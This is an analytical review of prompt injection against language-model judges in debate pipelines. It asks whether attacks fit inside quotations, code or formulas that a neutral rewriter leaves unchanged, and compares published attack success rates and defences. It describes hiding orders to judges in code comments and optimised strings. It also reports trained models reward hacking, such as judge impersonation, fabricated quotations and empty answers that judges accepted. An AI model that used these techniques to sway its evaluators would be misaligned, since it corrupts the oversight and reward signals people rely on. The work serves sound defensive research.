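# Prompt injection against language-model judges through text that a neutral rewriter leaves unchanged

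## The judge, the rewriter and the text it must not change

A language-model judge is a language model that reads submitted text and returns a verdict, a score or a preference. It may score a single answer on a numerical scale or pick the better of two answers. Developers use judges to rank chatbots, select training data and supply the reward signal for training other models. Some researchers have also tried them on scientific peer review. People use models for this work mainly because human markers are slow and cost money.

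Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way of supervising models. Two models, the debaters, argue for opposing assigned answers to the same question and attack each other's claims, and then a judge picks a winner. A debater earns a reward when the judge accepts its answer. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) describe the premise that truthful arguments should be easier to defend than false ones when an opponent has a strong incentive to find the flaws. If that holds, a person or a weaker model could supervise a much more capable model by judging its debates.

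The rewards can be very simple. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. The trained model writes a solution as the solver and critiques it as the critic, and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. Apart from penalties for length and format, each role's reward is its share of the votes, so if six votes go to the solver, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The debater prompt printed in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls for persuasive rhetoric alongside logic and makes winning the primary objective.

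Prompt injection is text supplied as data that a model treats as an instruction. It is possible because a language model receives instructions and data in one stream. The judge's prompt in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) is typical. It gives the operator's instructions, then the two answers, each between lines marking its start and end. Those markers are also just text, so if an answer contains a sentence addressed to the judge, nothing in the format prevents the model from acting on it.

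In a debate pipeline, the judge reads text written by a party with a strong interest in the verdict. One precaution is a neutral rewriter, a trusted model that restates each argument in a fixed plain style before the judge sees it. Designers usually exempt quotations, code, formulas and numbers, because changing those would change the evidence. The rewriter must copy these exempt spans character for character, so their author can still put exact text in front of the judge. No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether this is enough for an attack to succeed. Most of the evidence comes from related cases, such as judges that work without a rewriter.

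### Why rewrite an argument before judging it

Judges respond to style as well as content. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) had judges rate chatbot answers on five criteria as well as overall. Averaged over four judges, the style rating had a correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, against 0.881 for correctness. The correlations alone would be weak evidence, since a judge that favours an answer may raise its score on every criterion. Stronger evidence comes from a second test, in which they spoiled good answers in different ways. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%.

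Those judges are now outdated, but later ones show a similar preference. Soumik (2026, *Judging the Judges*) gave five judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in markdown (headings, bold type, bullet points) and one in plain prose. He scored each judge by the share of pairs on which it preferred markdown minus the share on which it preferred prose. Four judges scored between 0.40 and 0.76, and the fifth, GPT-4o, scored 0.10. Two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on a subsample of 30 pairs, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Thirty pairs is a small sample, and the judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

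An attacker can search for edits that raise a particular judge's scores. Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Bias into Bugs*, built an attack that starts from an ordinary answer and edits it over 25 rounds. Each round applies one of eight kinds of edit, such as padding the text or adding an emoji, and the change in the judge's score guides the next choice. Scores rose by one to two points on a nine-point scale. The reported success rate is above 65%. The main text counts any increase over the original answer's score as a success, while an appendix requires a gain of at least one point or a changed preference. Choosing the edits at random did nearly as well in several settings, which suggests that the edits matter more than the search.

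Debate does not remove the problem. Liu and colleagues wrote 68 dialogues about detective stories with known culprits and gave one side a manipulative technique (anchoring, fallacies, jargon or length). The verdicts of 369 human adjudicators moved 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), although no single technique had a significant effect. The long version also included an extra supporting reason, so part of the effect may not come from style. Six language models were used only to screen the dialogues. A dialogue was kept if at least one model shifted towards the manipulated side and none shifted away, so the models' shifts partly reflect this selection. Better evidence about model judges comes from training. When Kenton and colleagues did not limit the length of critiques, the critic's output grew until the critic won on almost every problem, and they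 had to impose word limits.

An operator could tell the judge to disregard presentation style, as in the judge's prompt from *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025). The operator could also estimate how much of a score comes from features such as length and headings, and subtract that amount. When Yang and colleagues tried this, the attacked scores moved by less than a tenth of a point.

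Rewriting worked much better. In the same study a helper model rewrote every answer to remove stylistic elements before the judge saw it:

| Benchmark and answer | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, attacked | 8.55 | 6.67 |
| AlpacaEval, not attacked | 6.35 | 6.29 |
| ArenaHard, attacked | 8.50 | 5.51 |
| ArenaHard, not attacked | 6.09 | 5.45 |

Most of the attacker's gain disappeared. On ArenaHard the honest answers also lost more than half a point, and Yang and colleagues warn that rewriting can distort normal answers. This is direct evidence about putting a rewriter in front of a judge, but the texts were chatbot answers and the attack was stylistic, so it is only weak evidence about debates and doesn't cover text exempt from rewriting.

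Changing the style of a text only partly corrects a judge's bias and errors. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that restyling answers cut one small model's measured preference for its own output from 18.7% to 7.2%. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), 72 student solutions that a judge had badly misgraded were rewritten in a standard format, and the judge still badly misgraded 88.9% of them. Rewriting a solution does not help a judge that cannot follow the student's reasoning.

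### Why some of the text must stay exact

An invented case shows what is at stake. Two debaters disagree over whether a laboratory's program correctly estimates how fast a sample cools. The debater who says it does not submits two sentences of prose: "The program is an embarrassment, and anyone who has opened the instrument's manual can see why. It builds its estimate on a reading that operators are supposed to throw away." A quotation from the manual follows: "Operators must discard every reading from the first sixty seconds." Then comes the program itself, six lines long:

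```
def cooling_rate(readings, room):
    t0, first = readings[0]
    t1, last = readings[-1]
    ratio = (last - room) / (first - room)
    k = -log(ratio) / (t1 - t0)
    return k
```

The turn ends with the formula on which the program relies, where $T(t)$ is the sample's temperature at time $t$, $T_0$ its starting temperature, $R$ the temperature of the room and $k$ the cooling rate:

$$T(t) = R + (T_0 - R)\,e^{-kt}$$

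The complaint is that the second line of code takes the first reading in the list, however early it came.

Even a neutral rewriter can introduce errors into the formula, the code and the quotation. If it drops the minus sign in the exponent, the formula describes a sample whose temperature moves away from room temperature, and the debater appears not to understand the physics. If it renames `room` to `ambient` in the first line but not the fourth, the function fails on an undefined name, and the judge may blame the laboratory for the rewriter's bug. The quotation is the easiest to damage. If the rewriter changes "must discard" to "should generally discard", the quoted rule would allow the laboratory to keep the reading.

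Real rewriters make such changes even when told not to. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, needed rewrites of machine-learning papers that preserved the facts and the strength of the claims. In their pilot, none of 28 whole-paper rewrites passed the checks. The failed rewrites altered hedges, changed qualifications about novelty or confused intended work with completed work. Of the single-paragraph rewrites, 70.5% passed. Their writing model was also told to make each paragraph more convincing to reviewers, an instruction a neutral rewriter would not have, so the pass rate may not carry over.

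Rewriting also damages technical detail. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) lists rewrites that spell out symbols in words, reformat units, lose the names of methods, and add parameters missing from the original. *PARSE* (2026), which proposes a tool for cleaning untrusted documents, gives an example in which a paraphraser turned a sentence from a company's annual filing into a remark about "substantial revenue growth" with no figure. The tool extracts numerical facts before rewriting and checks afterwards that they are still present.

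### One turn through the pipeline

With exemptions in place, the debater's turn goes through four stages.

1. In extraction, a program finds the quotation, the code block and the formula, stores a copy of each, and leaves a placeholder in its position. A placeholder is a neutral token that stands in for an exempt span while the surrounding prose changes.
2. In rewriting, the neutral rewriter receives two sentences and three placeholders. It might return: "The program is wrong. Its estimate uses a reading that operators should have discarded."
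3. In reinsertion, the program swaps each placeholder for the stored text.
4. In judging, the judge receives the question, the operator's instructions and the processed turns of both debaters, and returns its verdict.

The rewriter has removed the "embarrassment" and the appeal to "anyone who has opened the manual". The code has reached the judge exactly as the debater typed it, all 177 characters, including spaces and line breaks. The rewriter never sees the code in this arrangement, so a comment on the third line or an odd variable name would also have reached the judge unchanged.

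An injection can also get through in the prose that is rewritten. A paraphrasing prompt in *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), written for an experiment on identifying models, instructs the paraphraser to preserve every claim, number, qualification and instruction. A rewriter given that wording might restate an order addressed to the judge.

### Who controls what, and what an attacker wants

The operator controls the extraction program, the rewriter and the judge's prompt. The debater controls most of the rest:

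| Text | Who writes it | How it reaches the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | The debater | Reworded |
| Code and formula | The debater | Exactly |
| Quotation | The author of the source; the debater selects the passage | Exactly |
| Judge's instructions | The operator | Exactly |

The quotation differs from the other text the rewriter must not change because a third party may have written the quoted manual, and may have included a sentence meant to influence any model that reads it. A debater with no bad intentions could then deliver the attack by quoting the page that contains that sentence.

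It is prudent to assume the debater knows about the rewriter and its exemptions but cannot alter them or the judge. Debaters get very different amounts of practice. An outsider may have a couple of dozen attempts, as in the attack by Yang and colleagues. A debater in training gets a reward after every attempt, so an attack can emerge without anyone intending it. Kenton and colleagues also trained a solver without a critic, and it learned to insert commentary that impersonated the judge. This commentary appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them 60% of the way through. That experiment had no rewriter, and the solver in the debate version did not show the habit late in training.

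An attacker may have any of three aims. The first is to give the judge an order, for instance through a code comment that tells it which side to favour. The second is to shift the verdict with an optimised string, a sequence that automated search has found to shift a model's output, whether or not it reads as language. In the cooling example, the string could sit in a variable name. The third is to mislead the judge with false content, such as a sentence falsely attributed to the manual or code that the laboratory never ran.

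Only the order and the optimised string count as prompt injection. The string may contain no readable instruction, but like an order it steers the judge without giving a reason for any conclusion. False content does give a reason, though a bad one, and works only if the judge accepts it as true. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic trained by Kenton and colleagues began producing false content by fabricating direct quotations.

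Some cases are hard to classify. Of the eight "stylistic" edits that Yang and colleagues used, one appends an invented book citation and another claims that earlier evaluators gave the answer full marks. Both are false, but the second is also aimed at the judge. The distinction still matters for the choice of defence, because comparing the debater's quotation with the manual would expose an invented sentence but not a genuine one that happens to read as an order.

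## How much text an attack on a judge needs

An injection can go in an exempt span only if it is short enough to fit. Published attacks on judges range from a single character to more than a hundred tokens. A token is the unit in which a model reads text, usually a short word or part of a longer one. Some of the most effective attacks are 20 tokens long, short enough for a comment in a program. Placement also matters, because a string that works as the whole answer may do nothing in the middle of an argument. Some researchers submitted the attack as the whole answer, while others added it to an ordinary answer, as a debater would have to.

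### Orders addressed to the judge

The simplest attack is a sentence telling the judge what to output. The attacker needs no access to the model, only a rough idea of the judge's verdict format. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) uses a ten-word, 58-character template telling the judge to drop its instructions and award a particular score.

They also tried three more elaborate attacks. One puts a list of long, rare words before the order, a trick from the winning entry in a competition to write essays that judges would disagree on. Another puts text that suits the task before the order. The last, a search-based attack, repeatedly alters its text and keeps the versions that change the judge's output most. It requires many attempts at the judge but no access to the judge's weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

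An attack counted as a success if it changed a score by at least two points or changed the verdict in a comparison. The table also gives the rate at which verdicts changed:

| Judge | Direct order: success | Direct order: verdict changed | Search-based: success | Search-based: verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 29.1% | 73.8% | 35.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 57.5% | 41.2% | 72.3% | 53.7% |
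| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.1% | 43.2% | 58.2% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 18.5% | 45.7% | 26.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8% | 16.9% | 42.9% | 24.1% |

In a debate, changed verdicts matter more than shifted scores. Of the three small open models, Gemma-3-4B had the highest attack success rate but changed its verdict least often. The reported rates of changed verdicts may cover only the successful attacks, in which case the rates across all attacks are lower.

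There are other reasons to treat 73.8% with caution. Averaged over judges and tasks, the search-based attack succeeded 53.2% of the time when the attacker wrote only the submitted text, which is all a debater can do, and 68.5% when the attacker could tamper with the judge's instructions. The 73.8% figure is also odd because Maloyan and Namiot report 200 trials per judge, which would make every success rate a multiple of 0.5%.

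The same figure appears in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026), a doctoral thesis that Namiot supervised. The thesis reports it for one chatbot benchmark and the tasks of the essay competition, while the 2025 paper averages over four datasets, including a code-review set. The thesis figure is still best read as a second report of the same result.

Another experiment found hand-written orders much weaker. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked judges to choose between a good answer and a deliberately bad one that carried an order. The best of six hand-written attacks won 40.7% of the time against Llama-2-7B, which chose the bad answer 34.1% of the time with no order attached. Against Llama-3-8B, the plainest order won 4.5% of comparisons on one benchmark and 2.0% on the other,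 compared with 3.6% and 2.0% without it.

Shi and colleagues' experiment was harder to attack than Maloyan and Namiot's. Shi and colleagues repeated the judge's task after the answers, which makes it harder for an instruction in an answer to override that task. Their attack also had to make an absurd answer beat a good one, while Maloyan and Namiot's only had to change a score by two points. A debate is more like Shi and colleagues' comparison of two answers, and its operator can also repeat the instructions. But a debater's wrong answer usually comes with a plausible argument, so a weaker attack might be enough to decide the verdict.

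Maloyan and Namiot also tested filters, which try to detect the attack, and committees of judges, which vote:

| Defence | Direct order | Search-based attack |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity check | 45.3% undetected | 58.4% undetected |
| Filter for phrases typical of injections | 32.1% undetected | 63.7% undetected |
| Trained classifier | 39.8% undetected | 67.5% undetected |
| All three together | 18.5% undetected | 42.1% undetected |
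| Three judges, same architecture | 38.5% successful | 47.6% successful |
| Three judges, mixed architectures | 29.3% successful | 39.4% successful |
| Five judges, mixed architectures | 18.7% successful | 26.8% successful |
| Seven judges, mixed architectures | 12.4% successful | 19.3% successful |

Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is to a language model. This check flags text that is too predictable or too unpredictable, or whose perplexity varies a lot from one passage to the next. It might well flag an honest turn that moves from prose to code to a formula. Maloyan and Namiot do not report how often any of the filters raises false alarms, so it is unknown how often they would flag honest technical arguments.

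The committees look more promising, though the thesis overstates their benefit by comparing the 19.3% with the 73.8% for the weakest single judge. The average for the five single judges is 58.6%, so using seven judges cuts the success rate by about 39 points. It is also unclear whether the search ever targeted a committee. A debater trained against one could learn text that sways most of its members.

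### Sequences optimised for a known judge

Shi and colleagues' main attack, JudgeDeceiver, replaces the hand-written instruction with an optimised string of 20 tokens. The attacker needs the judge's weights and prompt, but not the rival answer or the order in which the judge will read the two answers. A program generates stand-ins for the rival answer, then uses the weights to change the string token by token until the judge picks the attacker's answer in either position. The search also favours strings that look like ordinary text.

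The tests covered four judges of seven or eight billion parameters and two benchmarks. When the string was attached to a bad answer, the judges chose that answer in 88.0% to 98.9% of comparisons on average. They chose it in both answer orders in 79.0% to 97.8% of cases, so swapping the answers and judging again would not have caught most of the attacks. Each benchmark supplied only ten questions, each with one bad answer and 50 good answers to compare it with. Every bad answer had its own string.

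Shi and colleagues adapted four methods for jailbreaking (getting a model to produce output that its safety training should prevent) and tested them on Mistral-7B. The two methods that produced the longest text, averaging 115 to 163 tokens, did worst and never succeeded more than 19.8% of the time. A third, at about 75 tokens, reached 53.6% on one benchmark and 39.7% on the other. The fourth used 20 tokens, the same as JudgeDeceiver, and reached 38.0% and 49.9%. JudgeDeceiver's advantage came from a search designed for judging, which varied the rival answers and the order in which the answers appeared. Longer text did not make up for the lack of such a search.

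The position of the string made little difference. On one question, with Mistral-7B as judge, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the string at the end of the answer, 94% with it at the start and 95% with it split between the two. This suggests that an exempt span near the start or end of a turn could carry such a string. These results don't show whether the string would work inside a code block, where the judge may read it as part of the program.

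A debater may not have the judge's weights, so Shi and colleagues developed strings on one model and tested them on others. Strings developed on Llama-3-8B succeeded 79% of the time on GPT-4 and 86% on Claude 3 Opus, while those developed on Llama-2-7B succeeded 5% and 39% of the time. An attacker can therefore sometimes succeed without the judge's weights, but the success rate depends heavily on which model was used to develop the strings. The search in these tests started from a different mix of words, so the 20-token length may not apply. All the target models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about judges an operator would choose today.

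Perplexity checks missed between 40% and 90% of the strings. Those rates are rough because each test used only ten strings, but searching for natural-looking text evidently weakens this kind of filter. Another check involved telling a model to repeat a fixed phrase and ignore the answer that followed, on the theory that an injection would stop the model from repeating the phrase. This check missed nine of the ten strings on one benchmark and all ten on the other.

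### Phrases that work on any text

A debater that can only write text cannot run JudgeDeceiver's search during a debate. It could still reuse one phrase in every argument, if some phrase works regardless of the text before it. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for such phrases with FlanT5-xl, a model of three billion parameters. They built each phrase from English words, adding at each step the word that most raised the model's judgments across a small set of texts (40 summaries or 24 chat replies). They then appended the phrase to other texts from the same benchmarks.

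Four words were enough to raise scores sharply, but they hardly moved comparisons between two texts:

| Texts and quality judged | Score out of 5, before and after | Average chance of winning a comparison, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall | 3.73, 4.74 | 50.0%, 51.3% |
| Summaries, consistency | 3.88, 4.35 | 50.0%, 57.1% |
| Chat replies, overall | 2.93, 4.63 | 50.0%, 53.9% |
| Chat replies, continuity | 3.02, 4.32 | 50.0%, 54.1% |

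Each cell had its own phrase, optimised for that task and form of judging. Better judging in comparisons does not fully explain why the phrases affected scores more. For the continuity of chat replies, the two forms of judging matched human ratings almost equally well (correlations of 0.43 and 0.44), yet the phrase had far more effect on scores. Raina and colleagues suggest that a comparison makes the model weigh the attacked text against another, so a phrase has to work whatever the other text is.

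This is good news for debate, but only against weak attacks. JudgeDeceiver was also tested on judges that compare answers, and it still succeeded around nine times in ten or more. Its string was fitted to one question and had five times as many tokens as Raina and colleagues' phrase had words. Comparison seems to protect a judge from a short phrase that must work everywhere, but much less from an attacker who can prepare for a particular case.

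Raina and colleagues also tried their scoring phrases on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. All three were very susceptible when scoring the continuity of chat replies. The phrases worked less well on scores for overall quality, and results on summaries were mixed. Shorter phrases worked better on GPT-3.5, possibly because the longer ones were overfitted to FlanT5-xl. The researchers didn't test phrases optimised for comparisons on these models, so the experiment doesn't show whether a short universal phrase could sway a debate judge it wasn't optimised on.

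These phrases should be easier to detect than JudgeDeceiver's strings, because the search didn't select for natural-sounding text. Even so, a perplexity check was unreliable for some of them. For one two-word phrase, it flagged 98.8% of the attacked texts, but only 53.9% of the texts it flagged had been attacked. Half of the test texts contained the phrase, so flagging every text would have made the second figure 50%.

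### A few tokens in place of an answer

The shortest attacks come from Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. While training a model with a language-model judge, they noticed that the model's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens. These answers announced a solution without giving one, and the judge kept rewarding them. Zhao and colleagues then tested ten strings as complete answers, from a blank space or a punctuation mark to a seven-word sentence. The judge was given the question and a correct reference answer, and had to decide whether the submission matched the reference.

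The false-positive rate was the share of questions on which the judge accepted the empty answer. The highest rate for any string on any benchmark was 95.1% for Llama-3-70B, 57.7% for Claude 4 Sonnet, 53.6% for GPT-4o and 37.3% for o1. Averaged over all strings and benchmarks, the rate was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B but much lower for the proprietary models, at 12.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet, 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for o1. The attacker needed no access to any of these models.

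These numbers are a poor guide to exempt spans. The cooling program already contains three of the ten strings, since it has spaces and ordinary punctuation, but nobody would expect them to win the debate. The strings probably work because the judge has nothing else to assess. The format of the prompt also matters. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question, leaving only the reference and the submission, the average false-positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B on school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero.

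Master-RMs are judges trained to be more resistant to these attacks. Their training data combined 160,000 ordinary grading examples with 20,000 in which the submission was only the opening sentence of a solution, labelled as wrong. The smaller of the two Master-RMs accepted at most 2.9% of the empty answers, whichever string and benchmark were used. It agreed with human markers as closely as GPT-4o did.

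A fixed list of ten strings is a narrow test. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) built much larger pools from short continuations to which each judge model assigned high probability, keeping those of one to seven tokens that turned a "no" into a "yes". The attacker needs the model's internal probabilities, which is more access than in the study by Zhao and colleagues. When a string replaced the whole answer, the false-positive rate exceeded 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and benchmark. That rate counts a question if any string in the pool fools the judge, and one pool held 936 strings. The median rate for a single string was 30.3%.

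Li and colleagues then kept a wrong solution in place and added the strings after it, which makes this the most useful result here on very short attacks. The false-positive rate was 58.1% for Omni-Judge, a specialised grader, and 27.5% for Llama-3.2-3B. It was at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges, and zero for two other specialised graders, including a Master-RM. The strings again came from large pools, so a debater who had to choose one might do worse than these rates suggest.

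Some of the strings would be easy to remove even from an exempt span. Many that fooled Omni-Judge contained special symbols or labels imitating the structure of the judge's prompt. When Li and colleagues discarded every string with such features, or with words a verdict would use, Omni-Judge's false-positive rate on a separate pool fell from 30.4% to 1.4%. These strings again replaced the whole answer. The same filter lowered Qwen3-30B's rate only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary phrases fooled that judge too. A program that strips special symbols could not remove those phrases without altering the quotation or code around them.

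The two studies' results conflict for Zhao and colleagues' original ten strings. Zhao and colleagues found that one of the strings fooled General-Verifier, another specialised grader, on 87.0% of a set of competition mathematics problems. Li and colleagues report a rate of 0.00% across all ten strings for the same grader and problems. A difference in the judge's prompt is a likely cause, though neither paper confirms this. An operator therefore cannot use a published rate as an estimate for another pipeline, even one with the same judge.

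Li and colleagues also tested whether a model in training would find such text on its own. Five of ten runs on mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B as judge collapsed into output that the judge wrongly accepted, as did three of ten runs on school arithmetic. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned the judge to reject the strings they had found, none of the 20 runs collapsed. They report the same problem with a seven-billion-parameter model in training and with General-Verifier as the judge. Unlike these models, a debater has an opponent who would benefit from pointing out an empty answer, so it would have more reason to hide the text inside a real argument. These runs did not test that.

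### What fits in the cooling example

The table compares the lengths of the attacks with those of the three exempt spans, measuring the formula by its source text. An attack fits if it is no longer than the existing span. This standard is strict because the pipeline also lets the debater submit a longer quotation or add a comment to the program. Character counts marked "about" are estimates, at roughly four characters per token or seven per word.

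| Attack | Length | Quotation (66 characters) | Program (177 characters) | Formula (29 characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order | 58 characters | Fits | Fits | Too long |
| Rare words before an order | More than 177 characters | Too long | Too long | Too long |
| JudgeDeceiver | 20 tokens; one printed example has 87 characters | Too long | Fits | Too long |
| Adapted jailbreaks other than the 20-token one | 73 to 163 tokens, about 290 characters or more | Too long | Too long | Too long |
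| Universal phrase | Four words, about 30 characters | Fits | Fits | Borderline |
| Ten strings used as whole answers | 1 to 38 characters | Fit | Fit | All but the longest fit |
| Strings from the judge's own predictions | 1 to 7 tokens, up to about 30 characters | Fit | Fit | Nearly all fit |

Fitting into the available space is necessary for an attack to succeed, but not sufficient. The direct order is shorter than the quotation, but a debater could put it there only by inventing a quotation or finding a source that contains such a sentence. An attack is easier to place in a program, since a comment can hold any sentence without changing what the code does. A variable name cannot contain spaces, so an optimised string would have to be altered to fit in one and might stop working. A formula has little room unless it includes a text label. None of these experiments put an attack inside a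 quotation, a program or a formula within an otherwise honest argument, with an opponent free to point it out.

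## What rewriting removes and what exemptions let through

The neutral rewriter may remove an attack from ordinary prose, but it leaves quotations and programs unchanged. A debater gains from hiding an attack in a quotation or program only if it works better there than in prose. The harm from exempting quotations and programs therefore depends on how well rewriting works. Paraphrasing stops many attacks that were not designed to survive it, but an attacker who can practise against it may succeed almost as often as without it.

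### How a paraphrase can defeat an attack

Optimised strings should be the easiest attacks for a rewriter to defeat, because an automated search selects particular tokens in a particular order and a paraphrase replaces most of them. Jain and colleagues (2023) used paraphrasing against jailbreaks that ended in a run of unreadable tokens. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the paraphrasing model should keep the readable request but fail to reproduce the string, so the model under attack receives a plain harmful request and refuses it.

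The success of readable orders also depends on their exact form. Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind began one test with an order to Gemini 2.0 that succeeded on 4% of validation prompts. They removed vowels and changed the case of letters at random, keeping the best version at each step. After 100 steps the order still meant the same thing but succeeded 32% of the time. A rewriter that restored normal spelling should undo most of that gain.

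A paraphrase can also turn a command into a different kind of sentence. Suppose the debater in the cooling example adds a line of prose ordering the judge to rule against the program. The rewriter could handle it in several ways:

| What the rewriter does | What the judge might read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the order | Nothing | The attack is gone |
| Reports the order | "The debater asks the judge to rule that the program is wrong." | The judge learns of a request but receives no command |
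| Restates the order | "The judge should rule that the program is wrong." | The order survives in a plainer style |
| Turns the order into a fact | "The correct verdict is that the program is wrong." | The order becomes a false claim |
| Obeys the order | A new argument that the program is wrong | The attack has worked on the rewriter |

A rewriter protects the judge by deleting an injected order or reporting that the text contains one, but not by restating it, because the restated order still means the same thing. Rewriting it as a statement of fact could even help the attacker, since a judge trained to ignore commands in submitted text may have no reason to ignore a calm statement about the correct verdict.

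The rewriter is a language model too, so it can obey an order in the text it is given. It may also refuse to process text that it recognises as an attack. Shi, Lin and colleagues regard such a refusal as an extra layer of filtering, because the main model never sees the attack. In a debate, a refusal could remove the honest argument around the attack, so the operator would have to decide what the judge sees instead.

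An operator might tell the rewriter to delete every command. This would be risky without exemptions, because legitimate evidence often contains commands. For example, the whole dispute depends on the sentence from the instrument's manual, "Operators must discard every reading from the first sixty seconds". Exempting quotations keeps that sentence in the debate, but it would also keep a quoted sentence from the manual that addressed the judge.

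### Paraphrasing against an attacker who can practise

Researchers later tried paraphrasing against prompt injection itself. In tests on GPT-4, the input held data for one of seven language tasks, such as spam detection, followed by an instruction to do a task chosen by the attacker. Paraphrasing lowered GPT-4's average score on the attacker's task from 0.75 to about 0.21, but it also lowered the average score on the legitimate tasks by 0.14 when there was no attack.

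Scores fell most for summarising (from 0.38 to 0.22), detecting hate speech (from 0.79 to 0.50) and correcting grammar (from 0.48 to 0.01). The grammar score fell almost to zero because the paraphrase had replaced the sentences whose errors GPT-4 was supposed to correct. A judge would have the same problem if the rewriter corrected a faulty program before the judge assessed it.

Shi, Lin and colleagues give the attacker a harder goal. A user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar event, and the text Gemini retrieves contains an attack. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls a function that sends the user's passport number to the attacker. The number appears earlier in the conversation and differs between conversations, so the attacker cannot know it in advance.

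Three automated methods produced the attacks. Beam Search adds a suffix of random-looking tokens, while Actor Critic and TAP write in ordinary language. The table gives the success rate of the best attack that each method found. The Gemini 1.5 tests used emails and the Gemini 2.0 tests used calendar events:

| Model and defence | Actor Critic | Beam Search | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, no defence | 97.6% | 84.4% | 82.4% |
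| Gemini 1.5 Flash, paraphrasing | 1% | 0% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no defence | 98.2% | 99.4% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, paraphrasing | 0% | 0.8% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.0, no defence | 96.8% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0, paraphrasing, attack developed without it | 53.0% | 17.6% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 2.0, paraphrasing, attack developed against it | 31.2% | 4.8% | 95.2% |

In tests by Shi, Lin and colleagues, paraphrasing reduced attack success on Gemini 1.5 to nearly zero for two of the three methods. They describe this as true of all attacks, but their success rates for TAP, the third method, were 40% and 36.4%. Paraphrasing was much less effective on Gemini 2.0, even against attacks developed without it. Beam Search's success fell the most there, as expected of a method that relies on exact tokens.

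The last row of the table, the most important for a debate, shows an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence it must pass. TAP reached 95.2% after 1,080 queries to the defended model, against 100% with no defence, so paraphrasing lowered the best attacker's result by less than five points. Actor Critic and Beam Search did worse when they developed their attacks against the defence. Shi, Lin and colleagues suspect that the defended model gave the search poor feedback. An attacker who has TAP can avoid this weakness of the other two searches.

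Paraphrasing seems to have little effect on useful content in the Gemini 1.5 tests. A separate program scored 10,000 summaries of spam emails for quality. When another model paraphrased the emails first, the average score rose from 0.287 to 0.305 for Flash and from 0.297 to 0.316 for Pro. But spam emails contain little that a careless paraphrase could spoil. Shi, Lin and colleagues warn that the defence could do more harm to complicated or detailed text, and technical arguments fit that description.

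Gemini 2.0 is an old model, and leaking a passport number is a very different goal from winning a debate. Some of the differences favour the debater, which needs only to change a verdict, whereas the attacker in the Gemini tests had to make the model produce a precise function call. A debater in training may also get far more than 1,080 attempts. On the other hand, the attacks were long. One TAP attack that Shi, Lin and colleagues print has about a hundred words, too many for any of the exempt spans in the cooling example. Text that long would usually have to go in prose, but the TAP result suggests that a practised attacker could get it past a rewriter there, so the attacker may not need the exemption.

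### Defences tested on judges

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared defences on judges directly in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*. Their testing framework, RobustJudge, includes 15 attacks and eight defences, but paraphrasing is not among them. The closest defence is re-tokenization, which splits words into smaller tokens than the model would normally read. It breaks up an optimised string, as paraphrasing does, but leaves the wording and meaning of an instruction intact.

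Each test started with a deliberately poor answer that people had checked by hand. When the judge gave scores, an attack counted as a success if the score changed more favourably than a separate measure of the answer's quality. This definition is generous, because an attack that made the answer worse without lowering its score would count. When the judge compared two answers, an attack counted as a success whenever the judge failed to prefer the good reference answer.

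The defence results come from translations in six language directions. Without a defence, attacks succeeded about 59.7% of the time:

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Honest judging preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Re-tokenization | 16.8% | 29.7% |
| Perplexity check by passage | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| Language model asked to detect attacks | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Perplexity check on the whole text | 27.7% | 43.3% |
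| StruQ, adapted (structured format that separates instructions from answers) | 59.8% | 84.1% |
| Delimiters around the answer | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| Added instruction about manipulation | 61.8% | 93.0% |
| Judge's task repeated after the answer | 63.8% | 92.2% |

For the perplexity checks and the detecting model, the last column is the share of honest answers that the defence accepted, while for the other defences it measures how well they preserved the judge's scores for honest answers. The best detector in the table still rejected a third of the honest answers. The StruQ row implies a starting rate of about 66.3%, higher than the rest, so its small benefit is hard to compare with the other results.

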